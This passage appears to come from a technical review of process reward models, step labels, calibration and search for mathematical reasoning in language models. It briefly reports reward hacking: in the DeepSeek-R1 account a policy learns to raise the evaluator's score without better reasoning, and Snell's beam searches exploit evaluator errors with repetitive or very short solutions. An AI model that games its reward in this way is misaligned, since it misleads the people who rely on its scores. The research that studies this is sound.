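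The two kinds of step label matched in 56.9% of cases in the Game of 24 and 98.6% in GSM8K. The table gives the percentage of test questions solved with 20 candidates at each step. With a beam of 20, the search keeps every candidate, so the evaluator only ranks finished solutions. With narrower beams, the search relies more on the evaluator's scores for partial solutions.

| Beam size | Game of 24: outcome | Game of 24: correct | Game of 24: correct and helpful | GSM8K: outcome | GSM8K: correct | GSM8K: correct and helpful |
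|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 65.3 | 60.3 | 61.7 | 65.5 | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| 10 | 72.3 | 53.3 | 68.7 | 69.0 | 69.4 | 69.6 |
| 5 | 78.0 | 27.7 | 73.3 | 68.9 | 69.6 | 71.3 |
| 4 | 78.7 | 24.0 | 77.7 | 69.0 | 69.2 | 70.7 |
| 2 | 76.0 | 9.7 | 78.7 | 67.8 | 68.4 | 69.2 |
| 1 | 76.7 | 6.0 | 72.7 | 55.9 | 66.8 | 67.4 |

In the Game of 24, the evaluator trained on correctness ranked finished solutions almost as well as the others, but its accuracy fell each time the beam narrowed, from 60.3% to 6.0%. Llama2-7B got 8.8% of solutions right with no guidance. More candidates didn't help either. With 100 candidates and a beam of one, search using this evaluator solved 4.7% of the puzzles, compared with 84.3% using the outcome-trained evaluator.

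The likely reason is that a failed game contains no mistake until its end, where the trace must include a false statement that the result is 24. An evaluator of correctness can detect that error in a finished solution. Two steps earlier, all the steps are still correct, so the evaluator doesn't reject dead ends and they fill a narrow beam.

On GSM8K, the labels made little difference at most beam sizes. Yu and colleagues also measured the share of correct answers among the candidates left at the end of the search, before the final choice. With 20 candidates and each evaluator's best beam size, the share was 65.8% for outcome labels, 65.9% for correctness labels and 67.4% for correct-and-helpful labels. With 100 candidates, the shares were 68.9%, 69.1% and 70.4%, in the same order.

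Results on the two tasks suggest that predicting whether a partial solution will succeed helps a search when valid steps can fail to make progress, but is unnecessary when nearly every valid step helps.

The 98.6% match is between two labels for the same step and does not involve the final answer, so it does not establish Yu and colleagues' conclusion that logically correct steps in GSM8K typically lead to correct outcomes. Only about a third of Llama2-7B's sampled solutions were correct, so many that began soundly must have gone wrong later. The evaluators may have performed alike because sound prefixes were about equally likely to be followed by a mistake. In that case, ranking prefixes by their predicted chance of reaching a correct answer would give much the same order as ranking them by whether they contain errors.

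One GSM8K result fits neither account. With a beam of one, the outcome-trained evaluator reached only 55.9%, against 66.8% for the evaluator trained on correctness. It again reached 55.9% with 50 candidates, but 67.5% with 80 and 67.8% with 100. Noise in the scores would not explain such a sudden rise, although it does the most harm when the search keeps a single prefix.

The experiment also compares two ways of judging a partial solution by its possible continuations. In the Game of 24, a correct-and-helpful label records whether any continuation reaches 24, which makes it close to the best-continuation value of Cinquin and colleagues. Outcome labels instead estimate how often Llama2-7B itself succeeds. Both guided the search well, although the outcome-trained evaluator needed more training to match the other. For GSM8K, the outcome labels required only 7,473 reference answers, while either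 kind of step label required about 2.6 million annotations.

All of these comparisons used a single 7-billion-parameter model, and the Game of 24 is an extreme case because it has so many dead ends. Yu and colleagues noticed that some solutions to the game reached a right answer through a faulty step. An evaluator trained on outcomes can accept these solutions, while one trained on steps tends to reject them. This partly explains why outcome labels did best at ranking finished games.

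### Choosing answers and locating errors

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) of Alibaba's Qwen team compared evaluators on two tasks. The first was to choose among eight answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct to each question in seven problem sets. The second was to locate errors in ProcessBench, a collection of 3,400 solutions in which human annotators had marked the first error, if there was one. The ProcessBench F1 score is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on faulty solutions and the accuracy on error-free ones, so an evaluator that accepts every solution scores 0.

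Zhang and colleagues labelled 860,000 solutions in two ways. For rollout labels, Qwen2.5-Math models generated eight completions per prefix, which were used to assign hard labels. For judge labels, the larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct assessed the steps directly. Zhang and colleagues also trained evaluators on human labels from PRM800K and on the published rollout labels of Math-Shepherd. The last two columns of the table show accuracy on the part of ProcessBench drawn from OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems.

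| Labels | Solutions | Best of eight, % right | ProcessBench F1 | Olympiad errors located, % | Correct Olympiad solutions accepted, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 | 7.4 | 93.8 |
| Rollouts (Qwen team) | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 | 12.7 | 41.3 |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 | 24.7 | 97.1 |
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 | 35.7 | 87.3 |
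| None (majority vote) | – | 66.2 | – | – | – |

Of the Qwen team's three kinds of label, rollout labels were the best for choosing answers and the worst for locating errors, and human labels were the reverse.

The evaluators differ little in how well they choose answers, and none beat a majority vote. One problem set, Minerva Math, accounts for more than two thirds of rollout labels' one-point lead over human labels. The rule for combining step scores matters about as much as the labels. The human-label evaluator scored 64.9% with the product of its step scores, 65.6% with the minimum, and 64.7% with the last score.

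The differences in locating errors are much larger, but only the comparison between rollouts and the model judge uses the same solutions. PRM800K contains fewer solutions, from a different source, so its lead could come partly from which solutions people labelled.

On the GSM8K part of ProcessBench, the Qwen team's rollout-trained evaluator had the highest F1 score, 74.0, compared with 68.2 for the evaluator trained on human labels and 60.9 for the one trained on a model judge's labels. Its scores fell sharply on the competition problems, where it wrongly flagged errors in most of the correct solutions. Rollout labels should cause this kind of mistake on hard problems, because the policy completing the solution often fails even from a sound prefix. The evaluator trained on Math-Shepherd, which also uses rollout labels, accepted nearly everything, so rollout labels do not always make an evaluator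 too strict.

### Right answers reached by wrong steps

Zhang and colleagues argue that the best-of-eight results overstate how good the rollout-trained evaluators are. They manually checked correct answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and found that a substantial share came from solutions with flawed steps, especially on harder problems. A PRM should give those solutions low scores, but doing so lowers its accuracy in a test that checks only answers.

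ProcessBench contains 521 solutions that reach the right answer despite a wrong step. On the 259 that come from Omni-MATH, the hardest set, the evaluator trained on human labels located the error in 28.2%, while the one trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels located it in 1.2%. Both evaluators started from the same language model. Rollout labels can teach an evaluator to accept wrong steps, because the policy that completes the solution sometimes repairs the mistake and reaches the right answer.

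Zhang and colleagues distinguish checking steps from forecasting success, and they group rollout labels with value models, which forecast success.

Even a model that perfectly predicted a policy's success rate would do badly on ProcessBench. For example, a policy might solve a very hard question 5% of the time, both before and after a sound first step, but solve an easy question 60% of the time even after a mistake. The model would score the sound step 0.05 and the faulty step 0.60, so no single threshold could accept the first and reject the second. Search doesn't require this comparison because all its prefixes belong to one question.

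A larger ORM can pick answers about as well as a PRM and still be much worse at finding the step where a solution went wrong. A 72-billion-parameter ORM chose a correct answer from eight candidates in 68.9% of cases, compared with 69.3% for the Qwen team's best PRM. On ProcessBench, which tests whether an evaluator can find the first wrong step, the ORM's F1 score was 38.9 and the PRM's was 78.3.

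The same distinction suggests another explanation for a pattern that Zhang and colleagues consider a defect. In four published PRMs, the lowest step score fell on the final step in more than 40% of solutions, and they conclude that these evaluators have drifted from assessing the process to assessing the outcome. But an evaluator trained on rollouts should give the final step a low score when the answer is wrong, because earlier prefixes could still have led to a right one.

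Rollout-trained evaluators may forecast well despite low scores on ProcessBench, but their high scores in best-of-eight do not prove it, because every solution in that test is finished. Zhang and colleagues write in an appendix that value models are particularly suitable for search, but they did not compare the three kinds of label in a search. The objection also still applies when the reasoning itself must be sound, for example in a proof.

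### Filtering and correcting rollout labels

To train a better evaluator, Zhang and colleagues used consensus filtering, keeping a solution only if the rollout labels and the model judge's labels agreed on where the first error was. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed. An evaluator trained on these solutions did far better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels, but best-of-eight accuracy barely changed.

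As in GenPRM, the filter removes many of the cases where a forecast and a correctness check differ. For example, it would discard a Game of 24 solution that opens with 4 + 9 = 13, and solutions where the completing policy repairs a mistake.

Zhang and colleagues then compared soft and hard rollout labels on 3 million solutions and on the 1.5 million that passed the filter. The two did about equally well without filtering, but hard labels were clearly better with it. Requiring more of the eight completions to succeed before calling a step correct made results worse on both tasks. These findings support using the most lenient hard label to train a checker, but they don't show which label is best for search, where the difference between a 20% and an 80% chance of success matters.

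The final 7-billion-parameter evaluator, trained on filtered hard labels, reached 67.6% in best-of-eight selection and an F1 score of 73.5. It beat a majority vote on all seven sets of problems. Its performance came partly from the 72-billion-parameter judge, whose outputs determined which labels were kept.

In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried to correct rollout labels without a stronger judge. To measure the errors, they first had four models label the ProcessBench solutions, using eight completions per step, and compared these labels with the human annotations. Labels that placed the first error too early were mostly on questions the completing model seldom solved. When a label placed it too late, the model had corrected the first mistake and failed only after more errors accumulated. For the stronger Qwen model, these late labels occurred mostly on questions it could usually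 solve. Most of them were only a few steps past the true position.

SCAN therefore discards questions that the completing model seldom solves. It gives soft labels to the steps just before the apparent error and hard labels to earlier ones. The soft label uses the same kind of ratio as the test of Sun and colleagues, with the success rate after the step, $c_t$, divided by the model's success rate on the whole question, $SC(q)$:

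$$\hat y_t = \min\left(\frac{c_t}{SC(q)},\, 1\right).$$

Dividing by $SC(q)$ makes labels from easy and hard questions comparable, which helps an evaluator that must apply one threshold to all questions. This matters less in a search, because dividing all the values for one question by the same number does not change their order. The cap at 1 can remove useful information. If the model solves a question 30% of the time, prefixes with success rates of 40% and 90% both get a label of 1.

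Ding and colleagues trained an evaluator, SCAN-Pro, on 197,000 solutions. When it picked one of eight answers to each problem in four sets, its accuracy was 70.1%. On the same answers, an evaluator trained on PRM800K reached 69.3% and a majority vote reached 68.7%. SCAN-Pro also had a higher average F1 score on ProcessBench, 59.1 compared with 56.5 for the PRM800K evaluator.

That lead comes from the easier problems. SCAN-Pro scored 45.9 on the OlympiadBench part, below the 50.7 for human labels, and the two were level on Omni-MATH. SCAN-Pro located more of the errors in the OlympiadBench solutions (44.2% against 35.7%), but it still tends to reject correct solutions when the question is hard, and accepted only 47.8% of them here, compared with 87.3% for human labels.

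The advertised gain of 39.2 points in F1 is relative to Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which scored 19.9 when prompted to find errors without training for the task. The gain therefore does not measure the benefit of corrected labels over ordinary rollout labels.

### Labels for progress, tested in a search

*STEPWISER* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares three training labels on error-finding and search. All three use the same rollouts, 16 per step, on 40,000 mathematics problems. The success label is an ordinary hard label. The ratio label, like GenPRM's, divides the success rate after the step by the rate before it and applies a threshold of 0.7 or 0.8, depending on the model. The combined label uses the score of Setlur and colleagues, the value plus a weighted advantage, and is positive if that score is above 0.

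A step that lowers the success rate from 0.5 to 0.1 shows the difference. Its success label will usually be positive, because at least one of 16 completions is likely to succeed. Its ratio is 0.2, so the ratio label is negative. With the settings for the 7-billion-parameter model, the combined score is

$$0.1 + 0.8 \times \bigl[(1-0.9^4) - (1-0.5^4)\bigr] \approx -0.37,$$

so that label is negative too.

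To motivate the progress labels, Xiong and colleagues give the example of one step that raises the success rate from 10% to 50% and another that lowers it from 60% to 55%. With the thresholds they chose, all three rules label both steps positive if the estimates are accurate. In practice, the progress labels mainly penalise large drops.

Xiong and colleagues trained two evaluators on each kind of label. One was an ordinary classifier, and the other wrote an analysis of the step before judging it and was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for matching the label. In the search, the policy wrote one step at a time and retried up to five times when the evaluator rejected a step. The table gives the average ProcessBench score and the average accuracy of the search on MATH-500 and 1,000 other problems. Without an evaluator, accuracy was 31.2% for the smaller policy and 57.4% for the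 larger one.

| Evaluator | ProcessBench: success | ProcessBench: combined | ProcessBench: ratio | Search: success | Search: combined | Search: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B classifier | 27.2 | 29.2 | 24.1 | 33.4 | 33.5 | 35.2 |
| 1.5B with written analysis | 36.1 | 34.8 | 36.2 | 35.6 | 36.7 | 36.9 |
| 7B classifier | 38.9 | 39.7 | 35.7 | 59.6 | 61.5 | 61.3 |
| 7B with written analysis | 53.8 | 61.9 | 60.5 | 61.9 | 63.2 | 63.3 |

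Progress labels consistently produced better evaluators in the search, where they led by 0.1 to 1.9 points, but not on ProcessBench. Xiong and colleagues' general claim that these labels consistently produce better evaluators is therefore too broad. The training method often mattered more than the label. With success labels, replacing the 7B classifier with the evaluator that writes an analysis raised the ProcessBench score by 14.9 points. Equalising the numbers of positive and negative examples added 12.6 points for the 7B evaluator trained on ratio labels. Researchers who compare labels without accounting for such imbalances could easily attribute the resulting differences to the labels.

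Compared with success labels, ratio labels made both classifiers worse at finding errors but better at guiding the search, so choosing the label with the higher ProcessBench score would have meant choosing the worse one for search. Some of the classifiers' gain may come from extra computation, because those trained on ratio labels rejected more text and so gave the policy more attempts. Extra attempts cannot explain the gain for the evaluators that write an analysis. With ratio labels, these evaluators rejected less text than with success labels (295 tokens per problem against 346 for the larger model), and the search was still more accurate.

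## Measurements of foresight at different distances from the answer

Foresight is how well a trained evaluator's scores predict the outcome, and it can change with the number of steps still unwritten. It is distinct from horizon. An evaluator trained on final answers has a horizon that extends to the end of the trace, but its scores may still predict the answer poorly when many steps remain.

### Correlation, ranking and calibration

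One way to measure foresight is to correlate the scores of many prefixes with the outcomes of their traces, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Another is ranking accuracy, which is how often the better of two traces has the higher score at some intermediate point. Guessing gives 50%. Scores are calibrated if they match success rates, so about 70% of the prefixes scored 0.7 should succeed. A common summary of calibration, the expected calibration error, sorts the prefixes into bins by score and averages the gap between the mean score and the success rate in each bin, weighting each bin by its number of prefixes.

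An evaluator can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. If 60% of prefixes succeed, an evaluator that always returns 0.6 is perfectly calibrated but can't guide a search. One that returns half of each prefix's true probability of success is badly calibrated but ranks prefixes perfectly. Correct ranking is enough for best-of-N and beam search. But as Park, Greenewald and colleagues point out in *Know What You Don't Know* (2025), calibration matters when a system treats the score as a probability, for example to decide how many traces to sample.

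Even a perfect forecaster has a low correlation with the outcome early in a trace, because the policy has not yet made the choices that decide it. Let $f$ be the evaluator's score, $V$ the policy's true probability of success from the prefix, and $y$ the outcome. The score depends only on the prefix, so it can correlate with the outcome only through $V$:

$$\operatorname{corr}(f,y) = \operatorname{corr}(f,V)\times\operatorname{corr}(V,y), \qquad \operatorname{corr}(V,y) = \frac{\operatorname{sd}(V)}{\operatorname{sd}(y)}.$$

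The first factor measures the evaluator's accuracy. The second is the ceiling, the correlation a perfect forecaster would reach. Suppose that, late in the traces, half the prefixes succeed 95% of the time and the other half 5%. The standard deviations are then 0.45 for $V$ and 0.5 for $y$, so the ceiling is 0.9. If the success rates earlier in the traces are 70% and 30%, the ceiling there is 0.4.

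### Scores ten steps before the end

Cinquin and colleagues measured this correlation on 23 sets of mathematics problems for one language model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and the PRM released for it, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The correlation was about 0.5 near the end of the trace and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. They conclude that the PRM approximates value poorly and becomes less reliable further from the answer.

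The 0.5 is clear evidence of evaluator error. Once a trace contains its final answer, the outcome is settled, so the highest achievable value is 1. The whole shortfall therefore comes from the evaluator, apart from any mistakes in the answer key.

The fall to 0.37 is harder to interpret. Suppose that every trace has 20 steps, each step has a 2% chance of introducing a fatal mistake, and nothing else affects the outcome. About 67% of traces then succeed, and the ceiling ten steps before the end is 0.67. An observed correlation of 0.37 would mean that the evaluator's correlation with the true probability was 0.37/0.67, or about 0.55. That is no worse than at the end, so uncertainty about future steps would explain the entire decline.

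Real problem sets mix easy and hard questions, so the question alone helps predict the outcome, which raises the ceiling. With a ceiling of 0.9, the evaluator's own correlation would have fallen from 0.5 to 0.41. Cinquin and colleagues did not estimate the ceiling, so we can't separate the two causes using their figures. The comparison also uses different traces at different distances, because the sampled solutions averaged 9.7 steps and only the longer ones have a prefix ten steps from the end. These longer solutions probably belong to harder questions.

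The correlation was higher on GSM8K and MATH, which the PRM's training covered, than on the other problems taken together. This gap held within about 30 steps of the end, and farther back both correlations were low. But for scores at the last step, the correlation was lower on GSM8K (0.56) than on two sets outside the training problems, SVAMP (0.70) and the 2024 AIME (0.62), a competition for strong secondary-school students. It was 0.71 on MATH and 0.31 on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions.

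This PRM is not a pure forecaster of success either, because the Qwen team trained it on consensus-filtered labels chosen to mark errors. Cinquin and colleagues suspect a credit assignment problem in the PRM's "offline reinforcement learning", but the scores of an evaluator that only checks existing steps would also correlate less with the outcome farther from the answer, because it can't detect mistakes the policy hasn't made yet. In the 20-step example, a perfect checker would give every sound prefix a 1 and every faulty one a 0. Its scores ten steps before the end would have a correlation of 0.67 with the outcome, the same as a perfect forecaster's.

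### From fading scores to search results

Cinquin and colleagues also used the PRM in several searches. The table gives the average accuracy over the 23 problem sets and the total number of tokens generated.

| Method | Scores that guide the choice | Accuracy, % | Tokens, millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8, last score | Finished traces | 72.7 | 82 |
| Beam search, four prefixes kept | Every prefix | 71.9 | 210 |
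| Greedy search, 6 candidates per step | Every prefix | 71.6 | 56 |
| Majority vote of eight | None | 71.4 | 82 |
| Greedy search, 20 candidates per step | Every prefix | 71.2 | 187 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | Finished traces | 71.2 | 894 |
| Greedy best-first search | Every prefix in the tree | 46.0 | 652 |
| At least one right answer among eight | – | 79.8 | 82 |

Neither beam search nor Monte Carlo tree search differed significantly from best-of-8, although both generated more text. Cinquin and colleagues attribute this to the PRM being less reliable further from the answer. Best-of-8 uses only the last score, where the PRM is most accurate, while greedy search depends on the score at every step. Greedy search did significantly worse than best-of-8, and more than tripling the number of candidates didn't help. Neither did the researchers' own method, which keeps sampling next steps until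 the expected improvement in the score no longer justifies sampling more. Monte Carlo tree search, which backs up scores only from finished traces, had the best average rank of the tree searches across the problem sets. Beam search can tolerate a misleading score because it keeps four prefixes.

This explanation fits the ordering, but the evidence for it is thin. Greedy search with six candidates scored only 1.1 points below best-of-8, and a p-value of 0.043 is weak evidence when a study compares more than a dozen methods with the best one. The average for Monte Carlo tree search includes an anomalous 31.7% on MMLU-STEM, a set of science and mathematics questions on which best-of-8 reached 74.0%. Without that set, tree search averages 73.0% and best-of-8 averages 72.6%.

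The PRM chooses among eight finished traces, so the gap between 72.7% and 79.8% reflects mistakes in grading answers and not a lack of foresight, though Cinquin and colleagues also cite it as evidence that the PRM is a poor value function.

Greedy best-first search always extends the highest-scoring prefix anywhere in the tree, so it can keep returning to short prefixes if they score higher than longer ones. Only 53% of its searches reached an answer, which limits its accuracy to about 53%, however well the PRM ranks prefixes of equal length.

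### Training intermediate scores to predict the final one

Reward models for chat assistants give a clearer example of scores that mean little before the end. They usually learn from pairs of responses, one preferred to the other, through the Bradley–Terry loss, which pushes the preferred response's final score above the other's. The loss ignores the scores at all earlier tokens. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, adds two terms to make those scores predict the final one, a method he calls temporally coherent reward modelling (TCRM). For a response with tokens $0$ to $K$ and a score $r_k$ after token $k$, the terms are

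$$L_{\text{lookahead}} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}(r_k - \bar r_K)^2, \qquad L_{\text{smooth}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}(r_{k-1} - \bar r_k)^2.$$

The bar marks a score that the term treats as a fixed target, so training moves only the earlier score towards the later one. The lookahead term works like a copied outcome label, and the smoothness term like a one-step temporal-difference target. Both targets come from the model's own scores, so training makes intermediate scores predict the model's final score for the response, even if that final score is wrong.

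Nikulkov trained the models on 90% of a set of 80,000 preference pairs and tested them on the rest. The table shows how often the models ranked the preferred response higher after reading half of each response and after reading all of it.

| Base model | Half read: standard, % | Half read: TCRM, % | All read: standard, % | All read: TCRM, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 48.0 | 63.5 | 83.9 | 84.2 |
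| Qwen3 1.7B | 52.3 | 57.6 | 86.5 | 86.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.0 | 74.3 | 90.3 | 90.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.1 | 84.7 | 92.6 | 92.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 60.1 | 88.9 | 93.5 | 93.6 |

The paper's headline improvement, from 50% to 88.9%, mixes results from different models. The 32-billion-parameter model that reached 88.9% started from 60.1%. The gains are still large, with almost no loss of accuracy on complete responses.

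The high mid-response accuracy also depends on the data. The two halves of a chat response are often similar in tone, care and relevance, so the first half can indicate which response people will prefer. The first half of a proof may be much less useful for predicting whether its last line will be right. After reading half of each response, a TCRM model based on Llama 3.1 8B ranked 84.6% of pairs correctly on test data from the dataset it was trained on, but 71.1% and 58.0% on two other preference datasets. Its accuracy on complete responses also fell, from 92.1% to 75.4% and 62.6%, so the loss was not specific to foresight.

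Nikulkov also tested whether the intermediate scores equal the expected final score. On average, they were too low for preferred responses and too high for rejected ones, and both gaps narrowed as more of the response became available. But a perfect forecaster would show the same pattern, because the test groups responses by how they turned out. If two responses each have an even chance of being good, the right forecast for both is 0.5, which is too low for a response that turns out good and too high for one that turns out bad.

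A better test uses the residual, which is the final score minus the intermediate one. If the intermediate score were exactly the expected final score, the residual would be uncorrelated with it. Nikulkov found a positive correlation, so high intermediate scores should have been higher and low ones lower. The intermediate scores therefore only approximate the expected final score, and the model does not fully use the text available at that point.

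### Calibration against sampled continuations

Rollouts directly estimate the true probability of success, so they can separate evaluator error from uncertainty about the outcome. Park and colleagues sampled eight traces for each question from each of six language models, then eight continuations from every prefix of those traces. They compared the fraction of successful continuations with the score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which Cinquin and colleagues also studied. The table gives the expected calibration error for three of the models, before and after the recalibration that Park and colleagues propose.

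| Model that wrote the traces | MATH-500: before | MATH-500: after | AIME: before | AIME: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.236 | 0.004 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.098 | 0.086 | 0.355 | 0.098 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.508 | 0.069 |

They also report the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the PRM's score and its target. Measured against single outcomes, the Brier score of a perfect forecaster is above zero whenever outcomes are uncertain. For a prefix that succeeds half the time, it is 0.25. Against the average of eight continuations, it splits into

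$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f-V)^2\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{8}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[V(1-V)\bigr].$$

The second term, sampling noise, can't exceed about 0.031. For Qwen-2.5-7B on AIME problems, the Brier score was 0.289, so at least 0.258 was evaluator error. That corresponds to a typical error of about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. On MATH-500, the Brier score was 0.101, and the typical error was at least 0.26. Nearly all the error on AIME came from scores that were too high.

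The training labels explain some of this optimism. Before any filtering, hard labels are often positive even for prefixes that usually fail. Park and colleagues note that the PRM also has no information about which model will finish the trace, so it can't lower its scores for a weak model. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) adds that wrong solutions often contain many correct steps before the first error, so positive labels can outnumber negative ones. It reports that several kinds of PRM give high scores to plausible but incorrect steps.

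Another experiment by Park and colleagues shows how the PRM scores a question before the model has written any steps, when the answer is furthest away. They used the score to decide how many traces to sample. If each trace succeeds with probability $p$, the number needed for a probability $C$ of at least one success is

$$N = \left\lceil\frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)}\right\rceil.$$

With $C = 0.99$, the rule samples 2 traces when $p = 0.9$ and 44 when $p = 0.1$. With the original PRM scores, it sampled an average of 1.04 traces per question on MATH-500 and 1.25 on AIME. Since it samples a single trace only when the score is at least 0.99, the PRM must have given a score that high to at least 96% of the MATH-500 questions and 75% of the AIME questions. R1-Qwen-7B answered about 14% of the AIME questions correctly with one attempt.

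These scores are far too high as forecasts, but a model that checks existing steps should score an empty trace highly because it contains no errors. An empty trace is also an unusual input for a model trained to score steps, so the scores are only suggestive, indirect evidence about the PRM's horizon.

To recalibrate the PRM, Park and colleagues fine-tuned it on rollouts from 500 MATH training questions. It learned to predict three quantiles of the success probability, so a system can use a cautious estimate instead of the middle one. On MATH-500, R1-Qwen-7B reached 86.4% accuracy with a fixed 64 traces. Choosing the number of traces from the cautious estimate gave 85.7% with 31% of the samples, while choosing it from the original scores gave 75.7%. Simpler corrections that rescale every score in the same way typically failed on AIME, since they can't adjust for the question or the step's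 position.

Better calibration does not necessarily mean more useful foresight for search. Llama-3.2-1B succeeds on only 0.4% of AIME attempts, so an evaluator that scored every prefix from those attempts near 0 would be almost perfectly calibrated without identifying which ones are worth continuing.

In *Distributional Process Reward Models*, Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026) recalibrated the same PRM with a different method, which predicts the whole distribution of success probabilities from the PRM's internal representation of the prefix. It reduced the expected calibration error by an average of 70% on MATH-500, though those figures include training data, and by 52% on AIME, which it wasn't trained on. Large errors remained on AIME. For Qwen-2.5-7B, for example, the error fell from 0.56 to 0.30. Their errors before recalibration are higher than Park and colleagues' for the same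 PRM, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. They caution that recalibration can't fix a PRM whose ranking is unreliable. With another PRM, ReasonEval-7B, their method worsened the Brier score for Qwen-2.5-7B on MATH-500 from 0.143 to 0.216.

Both studies pool prefixes from all positions in their main results, which show that the PRM's errors are large but not how those errors grow with distance. Grouping the same rollouts by the number of steps remaining would make it possible to estimate the ceiling at each distance, and therefore how much of the decline from 0.5 to 0.37 is error.

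### Uncertain outcomes and uncertain forecasts

A score of 0.5 can mean that the policy is known to succeed half the time from a prefix, or that the evaluator has little idea how often it succeeds. More evidence about the prefix would help only in the latter case. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, trained a PRM called BetaPRM to distinguish them. For each prefix, it predicts a Beta distribution over the success probability, with a mean $\mu$ that serves as the usual score and a concentration $\kappa$ that determines how narrow the distribution is. Its standard deviation is

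$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa+1}}.$$

With $\mu = 0.5$, a concentration of 99 gives a standard deviation of 0.05, and a concentration of 3 gives 0.25. BetaPRM learns from the number of successes among 16 continuations instead of treating the noisy observed fraction as exact.

In best-of-16 selection on four sets of problems with images, BetaPRM was on average 1.3 to 3.4 points more accurate than a standard PRM, depending on the base model. The selection rule penalised traces with many uncertain steps, so the gain reflects both the different training and the use of $\sigma$. Like other best-of-N results, this comparison does not test foresight.

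## Search compared with plain sampling, and the effect of scoring errors

Scoring prefixes is worthwhile only if it produces more right answers than using the same computation to sample complete traces. In their 2026 survey, Wei and colleagues report that Monte Carlo tree search routinely improves on greedy decoding by roughly 10–40% in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the final answer. But greedy decoding writes only one trace, so this gain includes the benefit of writing more text. A fair comparison gives plain sampling the same amount of computation and selects from its answers by majority vote or with the evaluator.

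### Results by budget and difficulty

In 2024, Snell and colleagues compared search with weighted best-of-N sampling on 500 MATH problems, using the same PRM for both. Their base policy was PaLM 2-S*, a Google language model, and they trained the PRM on its rollouts. They tested budgets of up to 256 sampled answers, not counting evaluator calls.

With small budgets, beam search was clearly more accurate than best-of-N. Its advantage shrank as the budget grew, and at the largest budgets it was often less accurate. Some of the solutions it found ended in repetitive steps that added no information, and others were only one or two steps long. Snell and colleagues take these as signs that the search was exploiting errors in the PRM.

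Lookahead search generally did worst. Snell and colleagues suggest that it exploits the PRM's errors most because it is the strongest optimiser. It also had fewer candidates to choose from at the same budget. The experiment does not separate these two explanations.

Question difficulty mattered as much as budget. Snell and colleagues sampled 2,048 answers to each question from the base policy and sorted the questions into five groups by its success rate. In the two easiest groups, beam search became less accurate as the budget rose from 4 to 256, while best-of-N did not. In the third and fourth groups, beam search consistently beat best-of-N. No method made much progress on the hardest group.

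This pattern makes sense if the evaluator is useful but flawed. On easy questions, most sampled answers are already right, so search has little to gain and can miss a right answer by favouring a prefix the evaluator scores too highly. Even rough guidance helps on harder questions, because the policy rarely produces a correct trace without it.

Snell and colleagues chose the best method for each difficulty group and nearly matched the accuracy of best-of-N with 64 samples while using only 16. They chose the methods on one half of the questions and tested them on the other. They did not count in the budget the 2,048 samples per question they used to estimate difficulty, which is eight times the largest budget they tested.

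They had also tried a PRM trained on the human labels of PRM800K, but even best-of-N easily exploited its errors. They suspect the cause was a mismatch between their PaLM 2 models and GPT-4, which wrote the solutions in that dataset. If they are right, an evaluator's errors depend partly on which model wrote the text it scores.

Later comparisons also found no single best strategy. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* reports that the best choice depends on the base policy and the PRM as well as on difficulty. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared strategies on eight open models with 7 to 235 billion parameters, and none was best everywhere. Beam search clearly beat best-of-N with the progress scores of Setlur and colleagues, but not with the PRM that Cinquin and colleagues tested.

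### DeepSeek's abandoned attempts

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company DeepSeek's technical report on a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning, describes unsuccessful attempts to use PRMs and Monte Carlo tree search. According to the summary in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the developers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct.

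*DeepSeek-R1* also reports reward hacking, in which the policy learns to write text that raises the score without improving the reasoning. Retraining the PRM to prevent this would have taken more computation and complicated the training. The paper concludes that PRMs can help rerank answers or guide a search, but that these advantages were small compared with the computation PRMs added during large-scale reinforcement learning.

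For tree search, the developers prompted the model to mark its reasoning steps with tags and used a trained value model to guide the search. They then trained both models on the answers the search found and repeated the process. Because the value model guides every step, its errors affect all the text the search produces. The developers could not train a value model good enough for the system to keep improving through its own searches.

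These attempts mainly concern training, and the developers do not compare search with sampling at a fixed test-time budget. They are evidence that evaluators are hard to train and maintain, but they do not show whether a good evaluator would help a model that is already trained.

### Searching long traces in large blocks

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write thousands of tokens before answering, so labeling each step takes a lot of work. In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) cut traces from four models at random points instead of dividing them into steps. They had the smallest model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, complete each prefix once, and labeled every token of each completion with its final outcome. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter evaluator on about 2.5 million of these examples.

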